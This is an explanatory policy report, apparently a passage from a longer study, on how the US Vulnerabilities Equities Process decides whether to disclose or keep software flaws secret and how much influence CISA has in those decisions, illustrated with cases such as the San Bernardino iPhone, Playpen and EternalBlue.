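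The emergency track does not clearly close this gap. It applies when someone is exploiting a flaw that is subject to a "prior and ongoing decision to restrict". Read literally, that wording does not cover a new flaw that the board has voted to disclose but whose disclosure is on hold only because of an appeal. Officials would probably act anyway, and the Charter does not stop them from warning organizations under attack, but the deadline for starting talks would not bind them.

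It is hard to tell how old the asymmetry is. According to the privacy group EPIC's *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, redactions in the public copy of the 2010 policy hide which body heard appeals and how much time was allowed for each step.

CISA's own right to appeal is also uncertain. An agency "participating in the VEP" may contest a decision, but the Charter does not make clear whether an office inside a department can do so without the department head's consent. That would be strange, since the representative speaks for the Secretary. In a committee of cabinet members or their deputies, the Secretary or deputy secretary would presumably make the argument, with CISA's director advising.

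The annual review partly makes up for these disadvantages, because a defensive agency that loses can try again without appealing. The agency holding the flaw has to win every year to keep it secret, since disclosure can't be reversed. If the defenders had a 20 percent chance at each review, and the reviews were independent of each other, they would have about a 67 percent chance of getting the flaw disclosed within five reviews (1 − 0.8⁵). But the reviews are not really independent, since the same members may hear the same arguments and reach the same conclusion. Each loss also leaves systems exposed to the flaw for another year.

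Reviews sometimes reverse an earlier decision to keep a flaw secret. Zero Day reported that ten of the flaws the government disclosed in 2023 were ones it had kept after a previous review. This does not show that a defensive agency argued successfully, because the flaws may have stopped being useful to the intelligence agencies.

### Who directs the process?

The Charter gives the job of VEP director to the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor". The director makes sure that agencies carry out the policy and may move the secretariat to another agency if the head of that agency agrees. The director's oversight could matter a great deal to CISA, because a defensive agency has few other places to seek help when other agencies ignore the rules.

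The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, months after it published the Charter. CyberScoop, a news site, reported that the White House picked Grant Schneider to head the process that June. Schneider was a senior director for cybersecurity at the National Security Council and also, at first in an acting capacity, the federal chief information security officer, a defensive job that involves keeping the government's own networks safe. He had also spent more than 20 years at the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to Lyngaas, in *Grant Schneider steps down as federal CISO, heads to private sector*. Either background might have shaped his judgment, but the public record contains too little about individual cases to tell which did.

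Schneider left in August 2020, and no later director's name appears to be public. The best clue to a successor is Schneider's title of senior director at the council, which makes officials who later held similar positions the most likely candidates. Under President Biden one of them was Steven Kelly, whom a US Chamber of Commerce speaker page describes as special assistant to the president and senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, held a higher rank and might have taken the role. She had been a top NSA official for more than a decade, according to The Record's *NSC's Neuberger on mitigating cyberattacks*. No public source connects either of them with the VEP director role.

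In 2025 the closest match was Alexei Bulazel, special assistant to the president and senior director for cyber. That May he told a conference in San Francisco that the United States could "punch back" at foreign hackers, and Defense One's *Top NSC official wants to normalize offensive hacking* (2025) described him as wanting to make hacking a normal instrument of American power. He was more balanced in September, when Nextgov/FCW's *US can focus on both offensive and defensive cyber* (2025) reported his view that offensive work should not detract from defense. If Bulazel directed the process, CISA was making its case to an official who publicly favored more hacking. But it is far from certain that he did, because neither report links him to the process. Who directs it in 2026 also appears not to be public.

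The Charter requires the annual report to note a change of director, but the full report goes to the agencies and the council's staff. According to Zero Day, the administration must also notify Congress's intelligence committees if it changes the policy. A few members of Congress may therefore know more about the director than the companies whose products the board discusses do.

Jason Healey's view of the director's importance carries some weight because he is also a former senior cybersecurity strategist at CISA. He told Zero Day that the process was one of the few places where the White House could "set the dial" between defense and offense. If he is right, CISA's influence depends less on its share of a seat than on what the president wants. The same ten members, voting under the same rules, could keep far more flaws secret if the White House signaled that it expected them to.

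### Winning when others disagree

The public has no list of cases in which Homeland Security wanted a flaw disclosed, the finder wanted it kept secret, and the board had to choose. Such a list would be the most direct evidence of CISA's influence. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Zero Day that the public cannot see how many decisions are unanimous, how many involve offensive agencies outvoting defensive ones, or how many follow an appeal.

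A lawsuit would be unlikely to produce a record of who voted which way. The votes are presumably classified, and even if they weren't, the government could invoke the exemption for internal deliberations. In EFF's case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the government to use that exemption to withhold even the names of small offices, which would reveal much less than a voting record.

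Counting votes would also credit CISA with disclosures that others secured. The NSA protects military and intelligence systems that run on commercial products, so its defensive staff often have the same reasons as CISA to want a flaw fixed. They work in the same agency as many of the people who find the flaws, so they may hear about a discovery long before the secretariat tells Homeland Security. If they persuade their colleagues to recommend disclosure, the case is settled before it reaches the board, and CISA only has to agree.

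## Which flaws never reach the board, and how does law enforcement use the exceptions?

CISA can argue only about flaws that an agency submits. The Charter lets agencies keep some flaws out of the process, but the details of when they may do so are classified. The FBI has also kept a flaw from the board by paying to use it without learning how it worked. In another case, the FBI would not tell the probable maker of the affected software whether the flaw had been reviewed.

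### The exceptions and Annex C

Section 5.4 of the U.S. Government's Charter allows exceptions for two broad reasons, partner agreements and sensitive operations. Partner agreements include contracts with private sellers and arrangements with foreign governments. Zero Day explains that flaws an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt from review, as are flaws a foreign agency shares under a memorandum of understanding. Without the foreign exception, the board could disclose a flaw that a British agency had told the NSA about in confidence, and the British would probably stop sharing.

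The public text does not define "sensitive operation." The phrase could mean a single mission too secret to share even with the board's members, or it could cover whole programs. The details are in Annex C, which is classified. The Charter also excludes some problems that it does not treat as flaws, such as the misuse of a product's own features.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the partner exception was new in 2017. The 2010 U.S. policy covered flaws that companies or foreign allies had disclosed to the government, which suggests that these flaws normally went to review. But censors blacked out several items in that policy's list of special cases, and one of them may have been the same exception.

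An agency that uses an exception keeps its own record of the flaw and reports it directly to the board's chair. The other members learn only how many flaws each agency has excepted. For example, CISA might learn that the FBI had excepted twelve flaws, but not that one was in a hospital pump. CISA could not claim an equity in that flaw or appeal, because it would not know about it. The chair could object, but the unclassified text does not specify what the chair may do about an exception that looks unjustified.

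A December 2019 provision in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title requires the Director of National Intelligence to give the congressional intelligence committees a classified annual count of excepted flaws, broken down by category. The director must also publish an unclassified appendix, but the law does not require it to include the exceptions, and ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* gives no figure for them. The public therefore cannot tell whether agencies excepted more flaws than they submitted, though the committees can.

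The same law requires each intelligence agency to identify the officials who decide whether a flaw must go to review, and to report any significant change in how they decide. These requirements cover only the intelligence community, which includes the FBI's intelligence staff but not the whole bureau, so they may not apply to the people who hack phones and computers for criminal cases.

### The San Bernardino iPhone

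In December 2015 Syed Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered his iPhone 5C but could not unlock it, because the phone could erase its contents after ten wrong guesses at the passcode. The Justice Department went to court to make Apple help. Apple resisted, and in late March 2016 the department announced that it had got into the phone without Apple's help.

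Apple might have learned what was wrong with its phone if the FBI had submitted its method to the VEP. In mid-April, unnamed sources told Fortune (2016) that a foreign company had supplied the technology and that the FBI could not submit it without that company's cooperation. On 27 April the FBI confirmed that it would not submit the method. Amy Hess, the bureau's head of science and technology, said in a statement reported by GBH (2016) that the FBI had bought the method but not the rights to the technical details of how it worked. She said that the VEP "cannot perform its function without sufficient detail".

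According to Fortune (2018), the Justice Department's inspector general found that senior officials had told the court they could not open the phone, which was true only because they had not asked the FBI's Remote Operations Unit, one of its most sophisticated cyber teams. Once asked, the unit went to an outside vendor, which produced the solution the FBI bought.

Five years later, a Washington Post investigation, quoted in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist’s iPhone* (Schneier, 2021), identified the vendor as Azimuth Security, an Australian company. A source had separately told Vice the same. Mark Dowd of Azimuth had found a flaw in open-source code from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which Apple used to let accessories connect through the phone's charging port. His colleague David Wang wrote an exploit that gave initial access and combined it with other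 exploits. The resulting tool, Condor, bypassed the erase feature, so the FBI could try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes.

ACS, the Australian Computer Society's news service, reports that the FBI tested Condor on other iPhones and paid $900,000 for it, but found little of use on Farook's phone. Mozilla patched the flaw about a month after the FBI opened the phone, without knowing that anyone had used it, according to BGR's *The True Story Of How The FBI Cracked The San Bernardino Shooter's iPhone*. The VEP played no part in Mozilla's fix.

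Hess was right in a narrow sense, since the board cannot weigh a flaw that nobody in the government can describe. But the FBI lacked the details because of the terms on which it bought the tool. Nextgov's *FBI will not share iPhone vulnerability in San Bernardino case* (2016) noted critics' view that agencies could manipulate the review in their own interest, and this case shows how that could happen. It doesn't show that the FBI meant to avoid review, because Azimuth may have refused to sell the details at any price the bureau would pay. FBI experts also had a working copy of the tool and might have been able to work out the flaw from it, but whether the contract allowed them to try is not public.

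### Why a tool escapes review when a flaw might not

The Charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a flaw. An agency that buys a written description of the flaw has that knowledge, so it must submit the flaw or rely on an exception. If the agency instead buys a sealed tool, or pays a company to unlock phones one at a time, it can exploit the flaw without knowing what it is. The FBI relied on this lack of knowledge in 2016, before the Charter and its Section 5.4 existed.

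The difference also affects oversight. An excepted flaw is still reported to the chair and counted, but a flaw that the agency itself cannot identify probably is not, because the agency has nothing to record. If so, even the classified figures that Congress receives would understate how many unreviewed flaws the government is using. Annex C may cover purchases involving such flaws, but the public text does not.

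Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that sellers would otherwise refuse to deal. Zero Day explains that a seller asks for a non-disclosure agreement when the sale is not exclusive and it hopes to sell the flaw to others. A patch would make the flaw worthless to all of them. Suppose a company expects four more police forces to pay $900,000 each for a tool like Condor. It would want about $3.6 million extra before letting the FBI disclose the flaw, and few investigations would justify that price.

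This is a serious argument, and it means CISA would gain only a limited amount if the exception disappeared. The government would have fewer flaws to use but might not have many more to disclose, because sellers would go to other buyers, who would still have the flaws.

But those other buyers are also a reason to worry, because a flaw on sale to several customers can hardly count as "nobody but us". *Hanging Internet Users Out to Dry*, by two Mozilla employees (Erwin and Shah, 2016), argues that a flaw from the "grey market", where governments and others buy exploits, may already be known to more people, some of them less reputable. The non-disclosure exception therefore exempts some of the flaws that most need review.

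### The Playpen investigation

In February 2015 the FBI seized the server of Playpen, a website for child sexual abuse images. The site ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. The FBI kept Playpen running for about two weeks and sent visitors' computers code that revealed their real addresses. The bureau calls this kind of code a network investigative technique. Playpen had 214,898 members, according to Fortune (2016), and prosecutors charged at least 137 people.

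One of them was Jay Michaud, who worked at a school in Vancouver, Washington. His lawyers asked for the complete code, including the exploit the FBI had used to get into his computer. In February 2016, Judge Robert Bryan ordered the government to hand it over. He reasoned that a man the government says it caught by hacking is entitled to ask how it did so.

The order worried Mozilla because Playpen's visitors used the Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox. The two browsers share several million lines of code, so a flaw in one might well be in the other. On 11 May Mozilla (2016) asked the court to make the government disclose the exploit to it at least 14 days before giving it to Michaud's lawyers. The company was confident that it could fix a flaw in that time. It pointed out that the court's protective order restricted copies of the material but not what people remembered, and that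 an exploit is probably short and easy to remember. Mozilla stressed in a public statement, *Advance Disclosure Needed to Keep Users Secure* (2016), that it was taking neither side in the criminal case.

Mozilla had already asked the government directly. Officials would not tell it whether the exploit affected Firefox or whether the flaw had been through the VEP.

In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government's Consolidated Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2016), prosecutors claimed a legal privilege for sensitive law enforcement methods and argued that disclosure "to anyone at all other than the Court" would cause harm. They also argued that Michaud did not need the exploit because he already had the code that had collected information from his computer, and the information itself. If he thought a virus had put the images there, they said, he could examine his own devices. They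 suggested that if the judge still wanted to penalize the government, he could exclude the evidence the hacking had produced.

Judge Bryan changed his mind on 12 May, after hearing the government's reasons in private. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order on Procedural History and Case Status* (2016), Michaud had a right to review the full code, but the government did not have to produce it. Since nobody outside the government would now receive the exploit, the judge denied Mozilla's request as moot. He wrote that Mozilla's concerns "should be addressed to the United States", according to ABA Journal's *Mozilla loses bid to learn about government hack in child-porn investigation*. Mozilla tried that too, but three months later Erwin and Shah wrote that officials had still not been willing to meet the company.

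Later in May, Bryan ruled that the government could not keep the technique secret and also use what it had found as evidence. In March 2017 the Justice Department asked him to dismiss the case. TechCentral.ie's *US DoJ drops child porn case to avoid disclosing Tor exploit* (2017) quoted the department's filing: "Disclosure is not currently an option". The charges were dropped within days, according to iNFOnews' *Child porn case dropped as US refuses to show software code*, but the department had asked for terms that would let it charge Michaud again.

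The department gave up a child pornography prosecution to protect an exploit that was at least two years old. That suggests it valued the secret highly, although Michaud's was only one of the Playpen cases and handing over the code might have affected the others. Michaud could put pressure on the department because the judge could exclude the prosecution's evidence if the code stayed secret. Mozilla had no similar way to press for disclosure, even though it had hundreds of millions of users to protect.

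It is unclear whether the Playpen exploit went to the board. The FBI could hardly have claimed that it lacked the technical details, as it did with the iPhone, because prosecutors had at first been willing to give Michaud's lawyers the code. The prosecutors also wrote that his case did not involve a non-disclosure agreement, but they were answering a complaint about a phone tracker that the FBI had supplied to local police, so the remark may have no bearing on where the exploit came from. The board may have reviewed the flaw and voted to keep it secret, the FBI may have used an exception, or it may never have submitted the flaw. Homeland Security might have argued for disclosure and lost, or might never have heard of the flaw.

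### Flaws that go straight to the maker

If CISA intends to quickly disclose a flaw that an outside researcher reported, or that turned up in an investigation of an attack, it can take the flaw straight to the maker. This exemption helps the defensive side. The 2010 policy appears to have been much stricter. It required agencies to put a flaw through the process before telling anyone outside the government, even if a company had reported it. On a literal reading, Homeland Security would have had to show a researcher's report to the intelligence agencies before helping to get the flaw fixed. The unredacted part of the policy exempts flaws from open, unclassified research that the government had paid for, but the secretariat at the NSA still had to be notified of them. The redacted items may have softened the rule, but if they didn't, researchers had a good reason not to report anything to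 the government.

CISA works mainly on the flaws that the Charter's exception covers. Through coordinated disclosure, it receives a private report of a flaw, connects the finder with the maker, and publishes the details once a fix is ready. If several companies use the same faulty code, CISA can help them release their patches together, so that attackers can't use the first patch to learn how to break into the other companies' products.

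In August 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads the CISA branch responsible for this work, said her team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time, clearly more than a year earlier. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), which reported her remarks, described a flood of reports from researchers using AI. CISA also oversees the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which gives each publicly known flaw a standard identifier so that companies know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs the program under a CISA contract that nearly expired in April 2025.

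By comparison, the VEP led to 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a count of open cases and the other is a yearly total. Many of CISA's cases would also have reached the maker without its help, because the researcher wanted the flaw fixed. But CISA probably contributes to far more repairs through this work than through the seat it shares on the board.

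CISA can also undo a decision to keep a flaw secret, even one it opposed or never knew about. If a researcher reports a flaw to CISA that the NSA is secretly keeping, the maker can patch it without a vote by the board, and the NSA loses its access wherever people install the update. But CISA has to wait for someone else to find the flaw, and until then it can do nothing for the people whose devices are exposed.

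## What does the public record show about which side wins?

No public document appears to identify a flaw that a defensive agency got disclosed over the objections of the agency that found it. The record consists of a percentage the NSA published in 2015, a leaked count from about the same time, one page of official figures for fiscal 2023, and a few cases that became public. Based on these figures, the government appears to disclose many of the flaws it reviews, but they don't show whether CISA has ever won an argument for disclosure.

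### Where the 90 percent figure comes from

The claim that the government discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews goes back to the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise*, an infographic posted in October 2015. The NSA wrote that it had "historically" released more than 91 percent of the flaws in products that had gone through its internal review and were made or used in the United States. In the remaining cases, the maker had fixed the flaw before the NSA got in touch, or the agency had kept it secret for national security reasons.

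The claim became broader as people repeated it. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) presented the figure as a share of all the flaws the agency had discovered. Almost a decade later, Zero Day described it as a share of the flaws that go through the VEP. The NSA's own statement was narrower than either and concerned the agency's internal review, which predates the interagency process by many years and now feeds into it.

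EFF commented that the statement needed "an asterisk or four". One qualification is that it excludes flaws in products neither made nor used in the United States. Healey suspects that the government either keeps all of those flaws or handles them some other way. A senior NSA official also told him in October 2016 that the retained share excluded flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in software that the maker no longer updates.

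The NSA also did not specify how soon it released the flaws. A news story carried by the Lincoln Daily News warned that the figure might mislead because the agency often uses flaws before disclosing them. If the NSA exploits a flaw for three years before telling the maker, that flaw counts the same as one it reported the day after finding it.

One of the omissions makes the NSA look worse than it was. Vendors had already fixed some of the vulnerabilities in the remaining 9 percent, so the agency must have deliberately withheld less than 9 percent.

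A percentage also doesn't show how many flaws the government kept. Nine percent of 30 flaws is about three, while 9 percent of 300 is 27. Healey estimated, with moderate confidence, that the government kept dozens of flaws a year before 2014. Dickie George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, has described keeping a flaw as "very rare". Both could be right if the agency was finding hundreds a year.

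The best figure for the period after the White House took over the process comes from a leak. Healey cites press reports from 2016 that in one year, probably 2015, the White House reviewed about 100 flaws and kept only about two for offensive use. A former National Security Council staff member who had worked on the process later pointed to the figure in his own articles, which Healey took as a good but imperfect sign that it was correct.

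Healey concluded with high confidence that the government was keeping fewer than ten flaws a year by then. He also argued that if the United States and its rivals were each keeping dozens or hundreds, investigators would catch more of them in use. The security company Symantec counted only 54 zero-days found in use in 2015. This is weaker evidence than the leak, because investigators only find attacks that somebody notices, and careful spy agencies try to avoid detection.

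### One page of figures

The 2019 law that requires the classified count of excepted flaws (50 U.S.C. § 3316a) also requires the Director of National Intelligence to tell the intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many the government disclosed. The unclassified appendix has to include only the number disclosed and how many of those are known to have been patched. Committee members can therefore estimate the share of submitted flaws that the government discloses, but the public can't.

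In March 2022 Congress began requiring that the appendix be published. Only one appendix appears to be public. It covers fiscal 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023), and Senator Wyden posted it as the Biden administration was ending. ODNI reported there that the process had led to 39 disclosures to makers or the public. Of these, 29 involved flaws that agencies had submitted for the first time, and ten involved cases reconsidered from earlier years.

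ODNI gave the number patched as "unknown", saying that the intelligence community does not collect this information. This is odd, because the Charter tells the submitting agency to follow up with the maker. If agencies did this, somebody in the government should have known what happened to most of the 39 disclosed flaws. Perhaps each agency keeps its own notes and nobody combines them, or perhaps the follow-up often doesn't happen. An official with a list of the flaws could also have looked many of them up, since makers usually announce their patches. For a defensive agency, the number patched matters more than the number disclosed, because disclosure does little for users until the maker fixes the flaw.

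Zero Day reports that ODNI should have produced appendices going back to 2018. Those for 2018 to 2022 are missing, and none for fiscal 2024 or 2025 appears to be public. The law lets the director skip a year's report after notifying the committees that the annual report required by the Charter has already gone to Congress with the same information. Because the duty to publish applies only to an appendix "submitted with a report", a director who skipped the report might not have to publish anything. There is no public sign that any director has used this exception, and the missing appendices may be late or unpublished.

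It is also unclear which agencies submitted the 39 flaws. The law's heading refers to the intelligence community's participation in the process, but its text covers flaws submitted for review without limiting them to that community. The total may therefore include flaws from the FBI's criminal investigators or from Homeland Security.

### How many flaws did the government keep?

The fiscal 2023 figures cannot show which side wins, but the number of flaws the government kept can be calculated for any assumed disclosure rate. If the board disclosed a share *s* of the flaws it saw for the first time, the 29 first-time disclosures would imply that it reviewed 29 ÷ *s* new flaws and that the government kept the rest. This assumes that the board decided every new case within the year and either disclosed or retained each flaw.

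| Share disclosed at first review | Reason for trying this share | New flaws reviewed | New flaws retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | The leaked count from about 2015 | 30 | 1 |
| 90% | The NSA's claim, rounded | 32 | 3 |
| 50% | An even split | 58 | 29 |
| 29% | Agencies still submit about 100 a year | 100 | 71 |

Every row fits what ODNI published, though the government keeps almost nothing in the first row and more than two-thirds of what it finds in the last. The last row is there because the leaked count was about 100 reviews in a year, and nothing public rules out a similar number in 2023.

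The leaked count also suggests that disclosures may have fallen sharply. If the White House reviewed about 100 flaws in 2015 and kept two, it may have disclosed as many as 98, compared with 39 in fiscal 2023. By then, agencies may have been finding fewer flaws, using the exceptions more, or keeping more of what they submitted. The leaked figure may also have been imprecise, or 2015 may have been an unusual year.

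In fiscal 2023, the government reconsidered and disclosed ten flaws it had previously retained. If its stock of retained flaws stayed the same size that year, it must have retained at least ten new ones. The board would then have reviewed at least 39 new flaws and disclosed 29 of them, which is at most 74 percent. The true share would be lower still if makers had also fixed some of the retained flaws without the government's help, because the government would have had to retain even more new flaws to replace them.

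If the board disclosed 90 percent of flaws at first review, about three flaws entered the stock that year while at least ten left it. Healey estimated in 2016 that the whole arsenal was probably in the dozens, so the government could have kept up that pace for only a few years unless it had more than he thought. The figures might also be compatible if the 90 percent includes flaws that the government discloses only after using them for some years. One year of data is too little to choose between these explanations, but it does make a steady 90 percent at first review look less likely.

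ODNI did not reveal how long the government had kept the ten flaws or why it disclosed them. Katie Moussouris told Zero Day that reviewers must have decided each time before then that the risk had not increased enough to stop using them. A defensive agency may finally have persuaded the others in 2023, or the government may have learned that criminals or foreign spies were exploiting the same flaws. In the second case, whoever spotted the attacks would deserve most of the credit for the disclosure.

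### Who gets the credit for a disclosure?

The share of flaws the government discloses doesn't by itself show how much Homeland Security influenced the decisions. Suppose the board reviews 100 flaws, and the agencies that found them recommend disclosing 91. Homeland Security objects to keeping the other nine secret and loses every time. Now suppose those agencies recommend disclosing only 50, and Homeland Security objects to keeping the rest secret and wins 41 times. The government discloses 91 flaws in both cases, but Homeland Security changed no decisions in the first and 41 in the second.

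The published figures can't distinguish between these cases. As Senator Wyden's aide complained, nobody outside the process knows how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. The classified reports may not help much, because the law doesn't require them to include votes or appeals. Wyden's office also told Zero Day that the reports don't give the intelligence committees enough information for proper oversight.

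Some evidence suggests that a high disclosure rate mostly reflects what the agencies that found the flaws wanted anyway. The NSA's 91 percent, published in 2015, was a historical figure, and the agency had made these decisions on its own until the White House took over the process in 2014. If the figure is roughly right, the NSA was already disclosing about nine in ten of the flaws it counted when no civilian agency could outvote it. Admiral Rogers told senators in 2014 that the NSA had "always employed" the principle of disclosing flaws in products that the United States and its allies use. In their 2026 essay, Daniel and Healey write that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the makers.

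Britain is a rough comparison. Its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, announced in late April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws to makers so far that year. Healey knew of no country other than the United States with a review process at the time, though Britain may have had a secret one. GCHQ's disclosures suggest that a spy agency will disclose a fair number of flaws even without a public process like the VEP.

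Many flaws are of little use to a spy, so a defensive agency might agree with the finders about most of them and still lose the cases that matter most. Finders have the most reason to fight to keep secret the flaws they can reliably exploit in widely used products, and fixing those flaws would also protect the most people. A disclosure percentage counts each of these the same as a minor bug in an obscure program. The NSA could have disclosed 99 percent of its flaws while it held EternalBlue and still have withheld one of the most damaging flaws in the history of Windows.

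### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had almost certainly come from the NSA. The first batch contained 15 exploits. Several used flaws that Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet did not yet know about in security products that American companies relied on.

Healey argued that the NSA should almost certainly have disclosed these flaws under the policy President Obama adopted in 2014. But the tools dated from 2013, when the NSA made these decisions itself. The 2014 reforms would not have forced the agency to reconsider, because the government did not periodically review decisions to keep a flaw before the Charter.

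Healey also cites a press report that the NSA had known for three years that outsiders might have its tools. The agency did not tell Cisco. It adjusted its sensors to look for anyone else using the tools, detected no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, and felt no obligation to warn the makers. Healey thought this might count as successful risk management, because the NSA kept its access and apparently nobody else had found the flaws. Such monitoring offers little protection once anybody can download the tools.

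The same batch included flaws in firewalls made by TopSec, a Chinese company with few if any American customers. Healey thinks any process that balances spying against American security would keep those flaws secret. A retained flaw is therefore not always a defeat for the defensive side, which is another reason to be careful with percentages.

EternalBlue, a far more powerful NSA tool, exploited a flaw in every version of Windows then on the market. According to ASIS International's *Prioritizing a Patch* (2020), the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quoted a Washington Post investigation in which former NSA employees said the people who deployed the tool marveled at its power and at the havoc it could cause if it ever got loose. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough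 to reveal to Microsoft, but the agency kept it secret.

The decision changed because the tool was stolen. Goodin reports in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that NSA officials warned Microsoft after learning that the Shadow Brokers had the tool. Microsoft released a patch for the supported versions of Windows on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published the attack code on 14 April.

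On 12 May attackers released WannaCry, which encrypted a computer's files, demanded a ransom for them and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. It infected more than 300,000 computers (SC Magazine) in at least 150 countries (Fortune, 2017). The patch had been available for 59 days, but many owners had not installed it.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused the government of "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Unnamed NSA officials defended the tool as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence. The agency's five years of use suggests that the tool may have produced a great deal of intelligence, but outsiders cannot compare that intelligence with the damage.

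Homeland Security probably had no part in the original decision to keep the flaw. If the NSA had held the flaw for more than five years by early 2017, it had it by early 2012, when the interagency process was dormant. If the NSA found the flaw before 16 February 2010, the rules did not require the agency to submit it. The debate the Post described took place inside the NSA, and the staff who worried about the danger lost.

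A Techdirt article speculated that the NSA finally took the flaw through the VEP when a leak looked unavoidable. This is plausible, but the agency does not appear to have confirmed it. If Homeland Security did get a say at that point, there was little left to argue about, because the NSA could no longer keep the flaw secret.

The defensive side might have done more between the patch and the attack. Goodin reports that the NSA officials who warned Microsoft failed to make clear to the public how serious the flaw was. In March 2017, a company's IT staff saw the patch as one of many Windows updates. Homeland Security's job included passing warnings to businesses, but it is unclear from the public record whether the NSA had told the department why this update was urgent. A warning that mentioned a stolen tool would have embarrassed the NSA but revealed nothing new to the Shadow Brokers.

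EternalBlue is strong evidence of what can happen when no defensive agency takes part, but much weaker evidence about the process today. Under the annual reviews that the Charter introduced six months after WannaCry, the board would have had to reconsider the flaw about five times while the NSA was using it. Each time, Homeland Security would have had a good case for disclosure, which some of the NSA's own staff had already made. Whether it would have won is a guess, because the board would also have weighed the intelligence the tool produced.

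### The Windows certificate flaw of January 2020

The outcome was better for CVE-2020-0601, a flaw in how Windows 10 and two versions of Windows Server checked certificates, the digital credentials that prove a website or program comes from whoever it claims to. An attacker could forge a certificate to make malicious software look as though it came from a trusted company, or to read traffic that a user believed was encrypted. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, urged everyone to patch, and in *A Very Important Patch Tuesday* he called the flaw serious because it could undermine the system of trust that homes, businesses and governments depend on.

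*Cryptic Rumblings Ahead of First 2020 Patch Tuesday* (Krebs on Security, 2020) reports that the NSA found the Windows 10 flaw in its own research. Anne Neuberger, who then headed the directorate, told reporters that officials had followed the VEP. But CyberScoop reports that she would not reveal when the agency had found the flaw or how long the review had taken. Windows 10 came out in July 2015, so the NSA could have known about the flaw for up to about four and a half years. Neither Microsoft nor the NSA had seen it used in an attack, though that does not show whether the NSA had used it before disclosing it.

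Nothing public shows what CISA argued before the decision, or whether it argued at all. CISA was ready to act on 14 January 2020, the day Microsoft released the patch, which suggests that somebody had told it in advance, either during the review or after the decision.

CISA's role after the decision is well documented. *Mitigate Windows Vulnerabilities from January 2020 Patch Tuesday* (2020), an emergency directive CISA issued the same day the update was released, ordered civilian departments to install it on every affected machine within ten business days and to send a first progress report within three. CISA advised them to disconnect any computer they could not patch in time. It planned to send the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Office of Management and Budget a report in February on agencies with outstanding problems.

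CISA's order to patch the Microsoft vulnerability was only its second emergency directive, according to Nextgov's *CISA Says Agencies Have 10 Days to Patch NSA-Spotted Microsoft Vulnerability* (2020). Bryan Ware, a CISA official, joined Neuberger on the call with reporters, and she was due to join him on calls urging companies and public bodies to patch.

CISA set a short deadline because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes. WannaCry had struck 59 days after Microsoft released its patch, and CISA gave the departments 15 calendar days. But the order did not cover the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies or national security systems elsewhere in government, and CISA could only encourage hospitals, companies and local governments to follow it.

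The order applied to all 49 flaws that Microsoft fixed that day, not just the one the NSA discovered. Some were in Remote Desktop, a feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, and two of those let an attacker take over a server without a password. CISA might have issued an emergency order for those two alone, but the rarity of such orders suggests that the certificate flaw, which it told departments to prioritize, played a large part.

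The NSA had its own reasons to disclose. Military and intelligence agencies also use Windows, and would suffer if an enemy could forge trusted software. The NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate had started work only three months earlier, after companies complained that the government shared too little about threats. Neuberger said her agency had "thought hard" about being named as the finder and had agreed in order to build trust. Most likely, the NSA itself recommended disclosure and CISA agreed. If so, CISA's seat on the board made no difference to the decision, but its order to patch made the disclosure more useful.

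The two Windows cases are a poor sample for judging who usually wins. The public learned about EternalBlue because of a theft, and about the certificate flaw because the NSA wanted credit for reporting it. Heartbleed can't be counted for either side, since the government denied holding it.

If CISA argued for disclosing a flaw and prevailed, the public record would probably not show it, because the maker would release a patch without mentioning the government. Neuberger said in 2020 that the NSA "routinely" shared flaws with makers and that only the public credit was new. Some of the 39 flaws from fiscal 2023 may have been disclosed because CISA argued for it.

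## Does AI bug-finding weaken the case for keeping flaws secret?

CISA's best argument for disclosing a flaw is that somebody hostile might rediscover it. Until 2017 there was very little data on how often rediscovery happens.

AI has almost certainly made it more likely that different people will independently find the same flaw. In 2026, models began finding thousands of flaws, and some developers of widely used software now receive reports of the same flaw from different people within days. This weakens the case for keeping secret any flaw that a widely available model can find. It is less clear how AI affects the case for keeping harder-to-find flaws secret, or how often the second finder is an enemy.

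### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, studied 207 real exploits from 2002 to 2016. Outsiders rarely see this kind of data, which came from a private group of exploit developers that the researchers call BUSBY. They treat the group as a rough stand-in for a government hacking unit. The public still did not know about more than half of the underlying flaws when the data ended.

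The paper estimated how long a flaw stays secret using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The average was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of flaw nor the type of product made a statistically significant difference, though the sample may have been too small to show one.

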